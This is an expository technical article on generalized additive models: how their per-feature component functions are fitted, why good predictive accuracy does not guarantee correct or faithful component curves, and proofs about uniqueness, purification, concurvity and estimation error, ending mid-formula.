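# Recovering per-feature component functions in additive models, and whether explanations are faithful

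## Additive models and three standards for judging them

An additive model predicts an outcome by adding up contributions, one from each input feature. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's risk of readmission from age and number of earlier stays. Each contribution depends on a single feature, so an analyst can plot it as a curve, and the curves together make up the whole model. Statisticians have worked with such models since the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers have since built versions from decision trees and neural networks.

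People read the curves as showing either what the model does with a feature or how that feature relates to the outcome in the world. The first reading is nearly always safe, but the second can be badly wrong even when the model predicts well.

### The model and one prediction

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, gave the class its name and its usual form. For an outcome Y and features x₁ to xₚ,

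g(E[Y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[Y] is the expected outcome given the features and β₀ is a constant. Each f is a component function (many papers say "shape function"), which takes the value of one feature and returns a number. A component can bend, level off or jump, whereas in linear regression it has to be a straight line. The link function g connects the sum to the scale of the outcome. For a price, g can leave the sum as it is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is commonly the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), because a sum can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

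Hastie and Tibshirani also require each component to average zero, which leaves the overall level to β₀. Without that rule one could add 5 to one component, subtract 5 from another and change no prediction. (When features depend on one another, a deeper ambiguity can survive the rule.)

Take an invented model of hospital readmission with β₀ = −2.0 and these two components:

| Age | Share of patients | f₁ |
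|---|---|---|
| under 50 | one third | −0.7 |
| 50 to 69 | one third | +0.1 |
| 70 and over | one third | +0.6 |

| Earlier stays | Share of patients | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | −0.4 |
| one | 30% | +0.3 |
| two or more | 10% | +1.5 |

A patient aged 74 with one earlier stay gets −2.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 = −1.1 on the log-odds scale. Inverting the link gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.1), or about 0.25. The constant alone would give 0.12, so this patient's age and history together roughly double the probability. In *InterpretML*, a paper on an open-source software package, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe the same procedure, in which each component acts as a lookup table and the model adds the entries and passes the total through the link.

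The link makes the curves a little harder to read, because contributions add up only on the log-odds scale and a curve's height is not in percentage points. Moving from one earlier stay to two or more adds 1.2 to the log-odds at any age, but it raises the probability from 25% to 52% for the 74-year-old and from 8% to 23% for a 40-year-old.

### Fitting the components

The oldest method is backfitting. It needs a smoother, a routine that draws a smooth curve through a scatterplot. Hastie and Tibshirani mostly used short local regression lines; splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, are now more common. Backfitting starts with β₀ at the average outcome and every component at zero. For the first feature, it subtracts the constant and the current values of all the other components from each observed outcome. The smoother fits a curve to the remainders, plotted against that feature,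 and this curve, shifted to average zero, becomes the new f₁. The method does the same for each remaining feature in turn, always subtracting the latest version of the other components. Because updating one component changes the remainders for the others, it cycles through the features until the curves stop changing. For a yes-or-no outcome, the log-odds of an observed 0 or 1 are infinite, so Hastie and Tibshirani use the current predictions to construct a working outcome on the log-odds scale, with a weight for each case, smooth that, and repeat.

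An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each component from many small decision trees. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the algorithm, which first sorts each continuous feature into bins that hold about equal numbers of cases. It grows a shallow tree that can split only on the first feature, multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate, and adds the result, bin by bin, to the table for f₁. It then fits a tree on the second feature to the remaining error and keeps cycling through the features, for 5,000 rounds in the settings that the *InterpretML* paper recommends. Because each tree uses only one feature, the model cannot contain interactions, which are parts of a function of several features that no sum of functions of fewer features can reproduce. Backfitting re-estimates a whole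 component at each visit, whereas boosting changes it by a small amount. The *InterpretML* paper explains that these small steps are meant to keep the order of the features from mattering and to reduce the effects of correlation between them. They do not guarantee that each effect is attributed to the right feature.

In a neural additive model (NAM), each component is a small neural network with one input. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) add the networks' outputs and a constant to get a prediction, then use backpropagation to adjust all the networks at once based on the prediction's error, whereas the other two methods fit components in turn. They then subtract each component's mean over the training data and add it to the constant. Because ordinary networks tended to smooth over sharp jumps, they also designed a hidden unit for jagged curves, which needed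 strong regularization (penalties and random deletions during training) to stop it from fitting noise. *BAM* (2026) lists other variants, including some in which features share a common set of basis functions and others that attach uncertainty estimates to the curves.

Restricting a model to a sum of single-feature components reduces accuracy less than one might expect. On a standard dataset of Californian house prices, Agarwal and colleagues measured a typical error of 0.728 for linear regression, 0.562 for a NAM and 0.557 for an EBM, compared with 0.532 for boosted trees, which can combine features, and 0.492 for an unrestricted deep network. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a spline-based model with pair terms (components that take two features) on a benchmark of 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 models. It ranked that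 high only with the pair terms, and did less well with single-feature components alone.

### Why people call these models interpretable

An additive model computes a prediction from only the constant, the components and the link. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) argue that each component's value can be regarded as its feature's contribution, because it depends on that feature alone and the model adds the values. Agarwal and colleagues call the plots "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction". They contrast this with post-hoc explainers, which explain an already trained model from outside. LIME, for example, approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple one.

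In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) class additive models as "modular", meaning that a person can interpret meaningful parts of the prediction process independently. They consider this a weaker property than being able to run through the entire model in one's head, as one can with a short list of rules. In practice, the features themselves also have to be understandable, as Agarwal and colleagues note, and Kishimoto and colleagues note that a very large number of components becomes unmanageable to look at.

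These arguments establish that a person can see what the model computes, but not whether the model predicts the outcome correctly or reflects its actual causes.

### Accuracy, recovery and faithfulness

Predictive accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes in new cases, for example by the average squared difference between them.

Component recovery is how closely the fitted components match those of the process that generated the data. For each feature j, a natural measure is the average of (f̂ⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(xⱼ))² over the data, where fⱼ is the true component and f̂ⱼ is the fitted one. This measure makes sense only if the process has well-defined components. Nobody observes the true components in real data, so recovery is much harder to check than accuracy.

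Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. This doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so an explanation of a bad model can still be faithful. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. For an additive model, this is easy to verify by adding the plotted values to the constant, applying the link function, and checking whether the result matches the model's output.

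A small example shows how the three standards differ. Suppose half the houses in a district have insulated walls, and the average monthly heating bill is 100 euros. Insulation puts a house's bill 20 euros below that average, lack of insulation puts it 20 euros above, and everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of 20 euros. Each house also has an energy certificate, which records the insulation correctly in 98% of cases and has no effect on the bill.

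Model A ignores the walls and uses only the certificate. It predicts 100 euros, minus 20 if the certificate records insulation or plus 20 if it does not. It predicts very well, with a typical (root mean squared) error of 20.8 euros, compared with 20.0 for a perfect model. Yet both of its components are wrong. The insulation component is flat when it should move by 20 euros either way, and the certificate component moves by 20 euros either way when it should be flat. The two components still describe Model A exactly.

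Model B has the true components but a constant of 130 instead of 100, perhaps because someone fitted it in a year of high energy prices. Its recovery is perfect, but its typical error is 36 euros, worse than the 28 euros from guessing 100 for every house.

Suppose an outside explainer attributes a 20-euro change in Model A's predictions to wall insulation. This explanation reproduces the model's output in 98% of houses and correctly describes how insulation affects heating bills. But it is false of Model A, because changing the insulation entry without changing the certificate leaves the prediction the same. An auditor who used this explanation to judge whether a forged certificate could change the model's prediction would get the wrong answer.

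The pattern in Model A also appears in fitted models. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated data in which three features directly affected the outcome. One of the three was a slightly noisy square of another feature, which had no direct effect. NAMs that used the three true features had a typical error of 0.528. NAMs that used the original feature instead of its square had an error of 0.539, with a spread of about 0.01 between training runs. The two sets of models are hard to tell apart by test score, though the second has a curve for a feature with no direct effect and lacks one for the feature it replaced.

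How often this happens depends on the data. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compared five ways of fitting an additive model to one housing dataset, and all five converged on the same curves. The paper makes an exception for strongly dependent features, such as average rooms and average bedrooms in that dataset, because the data determine the sum of two such components well but the separate curves poorly.

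### Plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. It is therefore not evidence that an explanation meets any of the three standards.

Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show how easily a plausible explanation can be taken for a faithful one. An explainer highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the classifier when the highlights looked sensible and distrust it otherwise. Their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the classifier. This matters in practice because a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation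 of a reoffending score may mistake it for the score's actual basis.

Additive models carry a different risk. Their curves are faithful to the model by construction, but a reader who sees a plausible shape may conclude that the curve is also right about the world. Model A's curve for the energy certificate, for example, looks reasonable.

### Early statements that accuracy is not enough

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes between prediction and explanation in statistics. Predicting means producing good values for new observations. Explaining means giving a causal account, which requires the fitted function to match the one that theory says produced the data. Shmueli treats the two as separate dimensions, so any model has some amount of each. Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, predicted well enough to be useful to navigators for centuries but explained little, because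 it was wrong about the heavens.

The mathematical core is a standard decomposition. The expected squared error of a prediction equals the irreducible noise, plus the squared bias (the error from using the wrong form of model), plus the variance that comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone who wants an explanation tries to get the bias down. Someone who wants predictions cares about the total and may gladly accept some bias for a larger cut in variance. A wrong model can then beat the true one. Suppose the outcome really is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise with variance σ². Dropping x₂ improves the expected predictions whenever

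σ² > β₂² × (the sum of squares of x₂ that x₁ cannot account for)

This is the one-feature case of a general inequality that Shmueli takes from earlier work. Suppose σ² is 1, β₂ is 0.3, and the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With 50 cases, the right-hand side is 0.09 × 50 × 0.19, or about 0.86, which is less than σ², so the model that omits a real effect predicts better. With 200 cases, it is about 3.4, and the true model predicts better. Shmueli lists the conditions that favour the wrong model: noisy data, small effects in the omitted features, high correlation between features, and a small sample or a narrow range in the omitted features. Applied datasets often meet several of these conditions.

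The same trade-off applies to each curve in an additive model. Hastie and Tibshirani choose how much to smooth by cross-validation, which scores each setting on cases held out of the fit, so how much real detail the curve keeps depends on prediction error. However, "explaining" in Shmueli's sense requires more than recovering the components. A model could recover the data-generating function of the measured features without showing what would happen if someone changed one of them.

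Nine years later, Murdoch and colleagues distinguished two sources of error in an interpretation. The model may approximate the relationships in the data poorly, which they treat under predictive accuracy, or the interpretation method may misrepresent the model. For the second they introduce descriptive accuracy, "the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures the relationships learned" by the model. Jacovi and Goldberg list this term among the other names for faithfulness. A third requirement, relevancy, is that the result give a particular audience some insight into its problem.

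One of their examples is an additive model with pair terms, which other researchers had fitted to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict death. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The asthma component was faithful to the model. It also matched the records, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma aggressively and more of them survived. Using the model to decide whom to admit would have been deadly. The researchers caught the problem because the curve was implausible to anyone who knew medicine.

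The framework does not include component recovery. Murdoch and colleagues use predictive accuracy to represent how well the model captures the underlying relationships, and they measure it by such means as test-set accuracy, which checks the sum of the components but not each one separately. Model A would pass on both kinds of accuracy they define. Beyond a good average score, they ask that accuracy hold up across classes of cases and that nobody interpret parts of a model that change under small changes to the data. This stability check would expose wrong components that change from one fit to the next, but not a component that is wrong in the same way every time.

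*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) places the three requirements in the lowest of five tiers. Yu also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Stability is in the third tier, and the fourth includes trials in controlled settings, where the investigator knows the true relationships and can check whether a method finds them.

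## Proofs about when component functions are uniquely determined

An investigator can check a fitted component against the true one only if the true one is unique. The additive formula does not guarantee this, because we can usually write the same function as a sum in several ways, each with a different set of curves.

### Constants

Centring every component at an average of zero stops constants from moving between components. In a model with only single-feature components, this can be enough to make the components unique. If two sets of centred components give the same prediction, up to a constant, for every combination of feature values, and dⱼ is the difference between the two versions of component j, then d₁(x₁) + … + dₚ(xₚ) is constant. This sum stays the same when x₁ changes and the other features are fixed, so d₁ must be constant. Since d₁ also averages zero, it must be zero. The same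 argument applies to every other feature, so the two sets are identical. The argument fails once the model has pair terms. It can also fail when features depend on one another so strongly that x₁ cannot change alone.

### Single-feature effects inside interactions

Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give a short example of what pair terms do:

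x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the two sides are equal everywhere. The component for x₁ is a line with slope 1 on the left and slope −1 on the right, where the pair term makes up the difference. An analyst who plotted only the single-feature curves would reach opposite conclusions about x₁ from two ways of writing the same model.

The trick works for any function, because a function of x₁ alone also counts as a function of x₁ and x₂. One can add any h(x₁) to f₁ and subtract it from f₁₂. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, write out the whole family for a product term. For any α and β,

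a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂ = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)x₁ + (c + dα)x₂ + d(x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

With a = 0 and b = c = d = 1, this is the function above. Setting α = 0 and β = −2 gives the version in which the component for x₁ decreases. Setting α = β = −1 gives (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, in which neither feature has an effect of its own and all the variation comes from the pair term.

Yes-or-no features have the same problem. "Both features are present" (AND) and "at least one is present" (OR) involve the same kind of interaction. Lengerich and colleagues rewrite each as the sum of a constant, two single-feature effects and a pattern that depends only on whether the features differ (exclusive or). The single-feature effects are the same for AND and OR, and the exclusive-or pattern has the same size but opposite signs.

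### The sum-to-zero condition

A uniqueness rule has to stop effects from moving between components of different sizes. The usual one comes from functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance), which splits a function into a constant, single-feature effects, pair effects and so on. The analyst first chooses a reference distribution μⱼ for each feature, such as its observed values or a uniform spread over its range. The sum-to-zero condition then requires, for each component f_S and each feature j in its group S,

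∫ f_S(x_S) dμⱼ(xⱼ) = 0 for every setting of the other features in S

A single-feature component therefore averages zero, as before. A pair term must average zero over x₁ at every value of x₂, and over x₂ at every value of x₁. In a grid of the pair term's values, every row and every column averages zero, which is a much stricter condition than a zero average over the whole grid.

The uniqueness proposition, which Park and colleagues take from earlier work by the statistician Giles Hooker, covers any two sets of components that satisfy this condition. If their sums agree, then each component in one set agrees with its counterpart in the other. (Both statements allow exceptions on combinations of values that have probability zero when each feature follows its reference distribution independently.)

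The proof also shows how to compute the components. Fix the features in some group U and average f over all the others, drawing each independently from its reference distribution. Call the result A_U. Any component that involves a feature outside U averages to zero, so A_U is the sum of the components whose features all lie inside U. With U empty, this gives the constant. With U containing only x₁, it gives the constant plus f₁, and subtraction yields f₁. Continuing upwards through larger groups leads to an inclusion-exclusion formula:

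f_S = the sum over all groups U inside S of (−1)^(|S| − |U|) A_U

Here |S| is the number of features in S. For a pair, the formula gives f₁₂ = A₁₂ − A₁ − A₂ + A, where A is the overall average. The right-hand side does not depend on any earlier split of f. *SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) applies the formula to a neural network after training, using each feature's observed values as its reference distribution.

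Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ again, with both features uniform on [0, 1], so that each averages 1/2. The overall average is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. Fixing x₁ and averaging over x₂ gives x₁ + 1/2 + x₁/2, and subtracting 5/4 leaves f₁ = (3/2)(x₁ − 1/2). By symmetry, f₂ = (3/2)(x₂ − 1/2). What remains of f is the interaction:

f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1/4 = (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

Starting from the version with −x₁ gives the same answer, because the function being averaged is the same. Since the reference distribution treats the features as independent, the variances of the components sum to the total variance. Each single-feature effect has variance 3/16, and the interaction has variance 1/144, less than 2% of the total. When the function is written as (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, the pair term contains all of the variance.

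The slope of 3/2 appears in neither of the original versions. It is 1 plus the average of x₂. For independent features with averages m₁ and m₂, the formula gives

f₁ = (1 + m₂)(x₁ − m₁) and f₁₂ = (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂)

The slope for x₁ is 1.9 in a population where x₂ averages 0.9, and 0 where x₂ averages −1. If x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages −2, then f₁ = −x₁ and f₁₂ = x₁(x₂ + 2), which is the decomposition that seemed perverse earlier. Its falling line correctly describes the average effect of x₁ in that population. So the component is unique only relative to a reference distribution, and choosing a different distribution can reverse its direction.

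Lengerich and colleagues fitted additive models with pair terms to imitate COMPAS, a reoffending score that courts use in bail decisions. The strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the reference distribution, which was uniform, the observed data or a blend of the two. They argue that the true data distribution is the correct one, which is reasonable for describing average effects in the population that supplied the data. But a court with different defendants would need a different reference distribution and could get different curves from the same model.

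### Purification

A fitted model may not satisfy the sum-to-zero condition, but one can convert it to a form that does without changing any prediction. Lengerich and colleagues call this purification. Their algorithm works on models made of lookup tables, including boosted trees once the trees that use the same features are added together. It starts with the tables that use the most features. In a pair table, it computes the weighted average of each row, subtracts that average from each cell in the row, and adds it to the matching entry in the single-feature table. It then does the same for the columns. When the pair tables are finished, it moves the average of each single-feature table into the constant.

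Take AND, with equal weight on all four cells. The pair table has 1 where both features are present and 0 elsewhere.

1. The row for x₁ = 1 averages 0.5. The algorithm moves 0.5 into x₁'s table, which leaves −0.5 and 0.5 in the row. The other row already averages zero.
2. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25. Moving these into x₂'s table leaves 0.25 in the pair table where the features agree and −0.25 where they differ.
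3. The table for x₁ now has entries 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. That goes into the constant and leaves −0.25 and 0.25.

OR ends with the same two single-feature tables, a constant of 0.75 instead of 0.25, and the signs in the pair table reversed.

One pass is enough when the weights are equal, but with unequal weights, correcting the columns can shift the row averages away from zero, so the algorithm repeats both steps until every average is zero. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges, and in their simulations with random tables, the first iteration made almost all of the correction.

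Purification sometimes changed the components a lot on real data. In boosted trees that could split on two features, fitted to Californian house prices, the original pair term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact. Another model, trained on intensive care records, fitted single-feature components before pair terms to keep the effects separate. Purification hardly changed its curve for age, but noticeably changed its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that appeared in many pair terms. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change any predictions, so that roughness was already in the pair terms.

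Simulations need the same treatment, even though the investigator writes the true function. Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests detect interactions between genetic variants. One of their simulated settings, "interaction only", had coefficients of 0 for each variant and 1 for the product. Another, "synergistic", had 1 for all three. Lengerich and colleagues purified both and found interactions of equal strength, but single-feature effects three times as strong in the synergistic setting (1.5 against 0.5). Comparing the two settings therefore largely tested the effect of changing the single-feature effects, not the interaction. Anyone measuring component recovery has to put the true and fitted functions into the same form first.

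### Dependent features

The inclusion-exclusion formula draws each feature independently, so it averages over combinations that may never occur, such as a house with ten bedrooms and three rooms. An obvious repair is to use the joint distribution and replace each A_U with the expected value of f given the features in U. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show what goes wrong. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ and the function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the repair gives

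f₁ = (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁, f₂ = (β₂ + β₁ρ)x₂, f₁₂ = −β₂ρx₁ − β₁ρx₂

The original function has no interaction. With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0 and ρ = 0.9, it equals x₁, but x₂ still gets a component of 0.9x₂. A spurious pair term of −0.9x₂ cancels this component.

Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA, published in 2007, avoids this. As Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, set it out, it chooses the components that minimise

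∫ (Σ_S f_S(x_S) − f(x))² p(x) dx

where p is the joint density of the features. The components have to satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, which means that the average of f_S × g under p is zero for every function g that uses only some of the features in S. For a pair term, knowing x₁ alone must give no help in predicting f₁₂, and neither must knowing x₂ alone. For the function x₁, Hooker's decomposition is a component x₁ and nothing else.

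The dependence between features can still change the shape of a curve. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.5 and f is again x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Given x₁, the product x₁x₂ has expected value 0.5x₁², so part of it is predictable from x₁ alone and cannot stay in the pair term. Solving the orthogonality conditions gives a constant of 0.5 and

f₁ = x₁ + 0.4(x₁² − 1)

f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − 0.4(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.3

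with f₂ like f₁. The curve for x₁ now falls until x₁ = −1.25 and rises after that. Under the sum-to-zero condition with the same two normal distributions, drawn independently, f₁ is the straight line x₁. Both answers are unique, and both add up to f.

Hierarchical orthogonality requires two components to be orthogonal only when the features of one are a subset of the features of the other. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) spells this out for three features, where a single-feature component is orthogonal to any pair component that contains its feature. It need not be orthogonal to the other single-feature components, so the component variances need not sum to the total variance. When the features are independent, the decomposition reduces to the classical one.

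Uniqueness also needs conditions on the data. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, prove it under assumptions that include a joint density relative to a product of single-feature measures. Ferrere and colleagues assume that the features fill a box and that their joint density stays between two positive constants throughout it. They construct the components from building blocks, each a product of polynomials, one per feature in a group, divided by the group's joint density. Dividing by the density makes the blocks orthogonal, because averaging a block against a function of fewer features cancels the density, and each polynomial integrates to zero over its own feature. This reduces Hooker's problem to estimating coefficients, but Ferrere and colleagues do not yet have a theory of how large the errors can be when the density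 is also estimated from data.

For tables, purification with the observed joint frequencies as weights computes the same decomposition. Strong dependence between features can make it slow. If two balanced yes-or-no features have a correlation of 0.9, a further pass over rows and columns can move as little as a fifth of what remains.

Some post-hoc explainers rely on an implicit decomposition. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features, which requires a rule for what the model predicts when only some features are known. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that each admissible rule corresponds to one decomposition of the model. Taking the expected prediction given the known features leads to the spurious interaction above. Fixing the known features and drawing the rest independently of them recovers the components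 of an additive model without interactions, even when its features are dependent.

### Concurvity

All these results start from a known function f and settle how to split it. Dependent features can also leave f itself undetermined.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions g₁ to gₚ and a constant c₀, not all zero on the data, such that c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0 in every case. The functions have to belong to the class that the model can fit. Leaving aside the trivial case where they are all constants, this means that some function of one feature equals a sum of functions of the others:

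h₁(x₁) = h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Then, for any number Δ, the sum f₁ + … + fₚ equals

[f₁ + Δh₁] + [f₂ − Δh₂] + … + [fₚ − Δhₚ]

Each bracket still depends on one feature, and the predictions for all cases in the data stay the same. If every h averages zero, the new components do too, so centring does not make them unique. Unlike a constant, which only moves a curve up or down, Δh₁ can change its shape.

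The simplest case is a duplicated feature. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the models x₁ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ make the same predictions there, but the second has two steep component functions with slopes of opposite sign. The models are different functions of two features and agree only where x₁ = x₂. Each has its own unique decomposition under the sum-to-zero condition, so the condition doesn't rule out either model.

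Component functions can be undetermined even when the features are uncorrelated. Siems and colleagues take a standard normal variable Z and let x₁ = Z and x₂ = |Z|. The correlation is zero, yet x₂ always equals |x₁|. If the outcome is x₂, a flexible model can attribute all of it to x₁, all of it to x₂, or any mixture. A model restricted to straight lines would have to attribute all of it to x₂.

Component functions can also fail to be unique when the data form clusters. In *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (1989), Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani consider two features that are either both negative or both non-negative. A step up at zero in one component and an equal step down at zero in the other cancel in every case. If the two clusters differ in their average outcome, no amount of data can show which feature accounts for the difference.

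Exact concurvity requires such gaps. If the features fill a box with positive density, x₁ can vary while the other features stay fixed, and the proof about centred components applies. The density condition that Ferrere and colleagues assume therefore rules out exact concurvity. Correlation alone does not cause it, and the components are still unique in principle when two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.99.

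Approximate concurvity is more common. Here h₁(x₁) differs from the sum of the other functions by a small remainder. Starting from the true function, moving Δ along that direction raises the expected squared error by Δ² times the remainder's mean square. The energy certificate that matched the wall insulation in 98% of houses is an example. Moving the whole 20-euro effect from the walls to the certificate raised the expected squared error from 400 to 432. If the certificate were always right, the error would not increase and the concurvity would be exact. With the imperfect certificate, a large enough sample of houses will separate the two features, but the number needed depends on how rarely they disagree.

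A fitting procedure may not reveal either kind. Buja and colleagues prove that backfitting always converges for a broad class of smoothers, but that under exact concurvity the solution depends on the starting point. They also show that cubic smoothing splines, which penalise curvature, have exact concurvity only when the features themselves are linearly dependent. By that criterion the pair Z and |Z| causes no problem, because the penalty on curvature picks out one solution. Buja and colleagues advise taking such results "with a grain of salt". If a direction shrinks by only 0.1% per cycle, about 90% of it remains after 100 cycles, and programs commonly stop by then. Other penalties need other conditions for uniqueness. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017), which fits piecewise polynomials, guarantees uniqueness when there is no concurvity among polynomial functions of the features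 and a further condition rules out similar coincidences among the pieces.

One can also check for concurvity before interpreting any curve. *Analysis of Additive Dependencies and Concurvities Using Smallest Additive Principal Components* (Donnell, Buja and Stuetzle, 1994) searches for the functions of the features whose sum is closest to zero. It finds concurvity in a well-known ozone dataset that others had already analysed with additive models.

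### What a convention settles

With a convention such as the sum-to-zero condition, two analysts who have the same function and reference distribution will draw the same curves. They can then compare training runs, or compare a fitted model with a simulated truth, without mistaking a different division of the function into components for a change in the model. The convention doesn't determine which function to use when the data are compatible with several. A penalty can force a choice, but Zhang and colleagues note that when two features are identical, the penalty of Siems and colleagues on correlated components will keep either one, with no reason to prefer it. Zhang and colleagues consider a single identifiable model sufficient when the main need is predictable behaviour, but risky when the goal is to learn about the data.

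Even a fully known function may have no components that correspond to anything in the world. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are an investment's growth rates in two successive years. Total growth is (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, which equals x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Its sum-to-zero decomposition is unique and gives the average effect of each year's growth, but the investment grew by multiplication, not by adding those components. Lengerich and colleagues point out that taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. For the investment, log(1 + x₁) + log(1 + x₂) is the logarithm of the final value relative to the initial one, and it has no interaction term. Whether the two years interact therefore depends on the scale the analyst chose for the outcome.

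## Estimation theory: how far good prediction limits the error in each component

When the true components are unique, a fitted model's components can be compared with them, but no fitted model matches the true function exactly. Good prediction is evidence of accurate component curves only to the extent that errors in separate curves cannot cancel when the model adds them up.

### From the error of the sum to the errors of the curves

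Suppose the true function is additive, and let hⱼ = f̂ⱼ − fⱼ be the error in component j, with both versions averaging zero over the data. Let h₀ be the error in the constant. The prediction error beyond the noise is the average of (h₀ + h₁ + … + hₚ)², whereas component recovery depends on the averages of h₁², h₂² and so on. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the joint density stays between two positive numbers L and U throughout that box, then

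E[h₁²] + … + E[hₚ²] ≤ (U/L) × E[(h₀ + h₁ + … + hₚ)²]

The proof compares the data with a uniform distribution over the box. Under the uniform distribution the features are independent, so errors that average zero there cannot cancel, and the mean square of their sum equals the sum of their mean squares. Going from the data to the uniform distribution multiplies the prediction error by at most 1/L. Going back multiplies the component errors by at most U. (Each error averages zero over the data, not over the box, but shifting it can only work in the inequality's favour, because a function's mean square is smallest around its own mean.)

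Theorems about component recovery usually assume some version of this density condition. *Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Extended Linear Modeling* (Stone, Hansen and colleagues, 1997) requires a density bounded away from zero and infinity. *Additive isotone regression* (2007), which covers components that only rise or only fall, first bounds the error of the whole fit and then uses a lower bound on the density to bound the error in each component.

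The heating-bill example shows how weak the guarantee can be. Wall insulation and the energy certificate agree in 98% of houses. Compared with an even spread over the four combinations, the density is 1.96 where they agree and 0.04 where they disagree, so U/L is 49. Model A, which uses the certificate in place of the walls, has a squared error of 400 in each of its two components, or 800 in total. Its squared prediction error is only 32 above the minimum, so the total component error is 25 times as large as this excess. One can tighten the bound from 49 to 25 because U only has to limit the density of each feature taken alone, which is 1 here, and 1/0.04 is 25.

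### Two correlated features

The same thing happens with straight lines. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and suppose a fitted model has one slope too high by d and the other too low by d. The components are wrong by d² each, 2d² in total. The predictions are wrong by d(x₁ − x₂), which has a mean square of

2d²(1 − r)

So the component error is 1/(1 − r) times the prediction error. The following comparison of several models uses r = 0.95, noise variance 1 and true slopes both equal to 1.

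| Fitted slopes | Mean squared prediction error | Total component error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.025 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.100 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 and −0.5 | 1.225 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.975 | 0.5 |

The second model makes one feature look three times as important as the other and adds 2.5% in squared error. The fourth gets the direction of an effect wrong and adds 22.5%. The last has the same component error as the second, but its errors are in the same direction and add up, which makes them easy to notice.

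Errors like the second model's are common in small samples. With least squares, d has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when fitted on 40 cases, and reducing that to 0.05 takes about 4,000 cases. A test set would not easily reveal the error either. With normally distributed features and noise, the gap of 0.025 reaches two standard errors at about 650 test cases, even when both models predict the same cases and one of them is the true model.

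The inequality with L and U does not apply to normal distributions, because their density gets arbitrarily close to zero, but a similar bound holds. If two features are jointly normal with correlation r, no function of one correlates with a function of the other more strongly than |r|. Total component error is therefore at most 1/(1 − |r|) times the prediction error, whether the component errors are linear or nonlinear.

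### How fast the errors shrink

If the factor is finite and the prediction error goes to zero, the component errors go to zero too. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, established how fast. Spline estimates of the components reach the same rate of convergence with any fixed number of features as with one, and no method can do better under the smoothness he assumed. If β measures smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives the components have), the squared error shrinks in proportion to

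n^(−2β/(2β+1))

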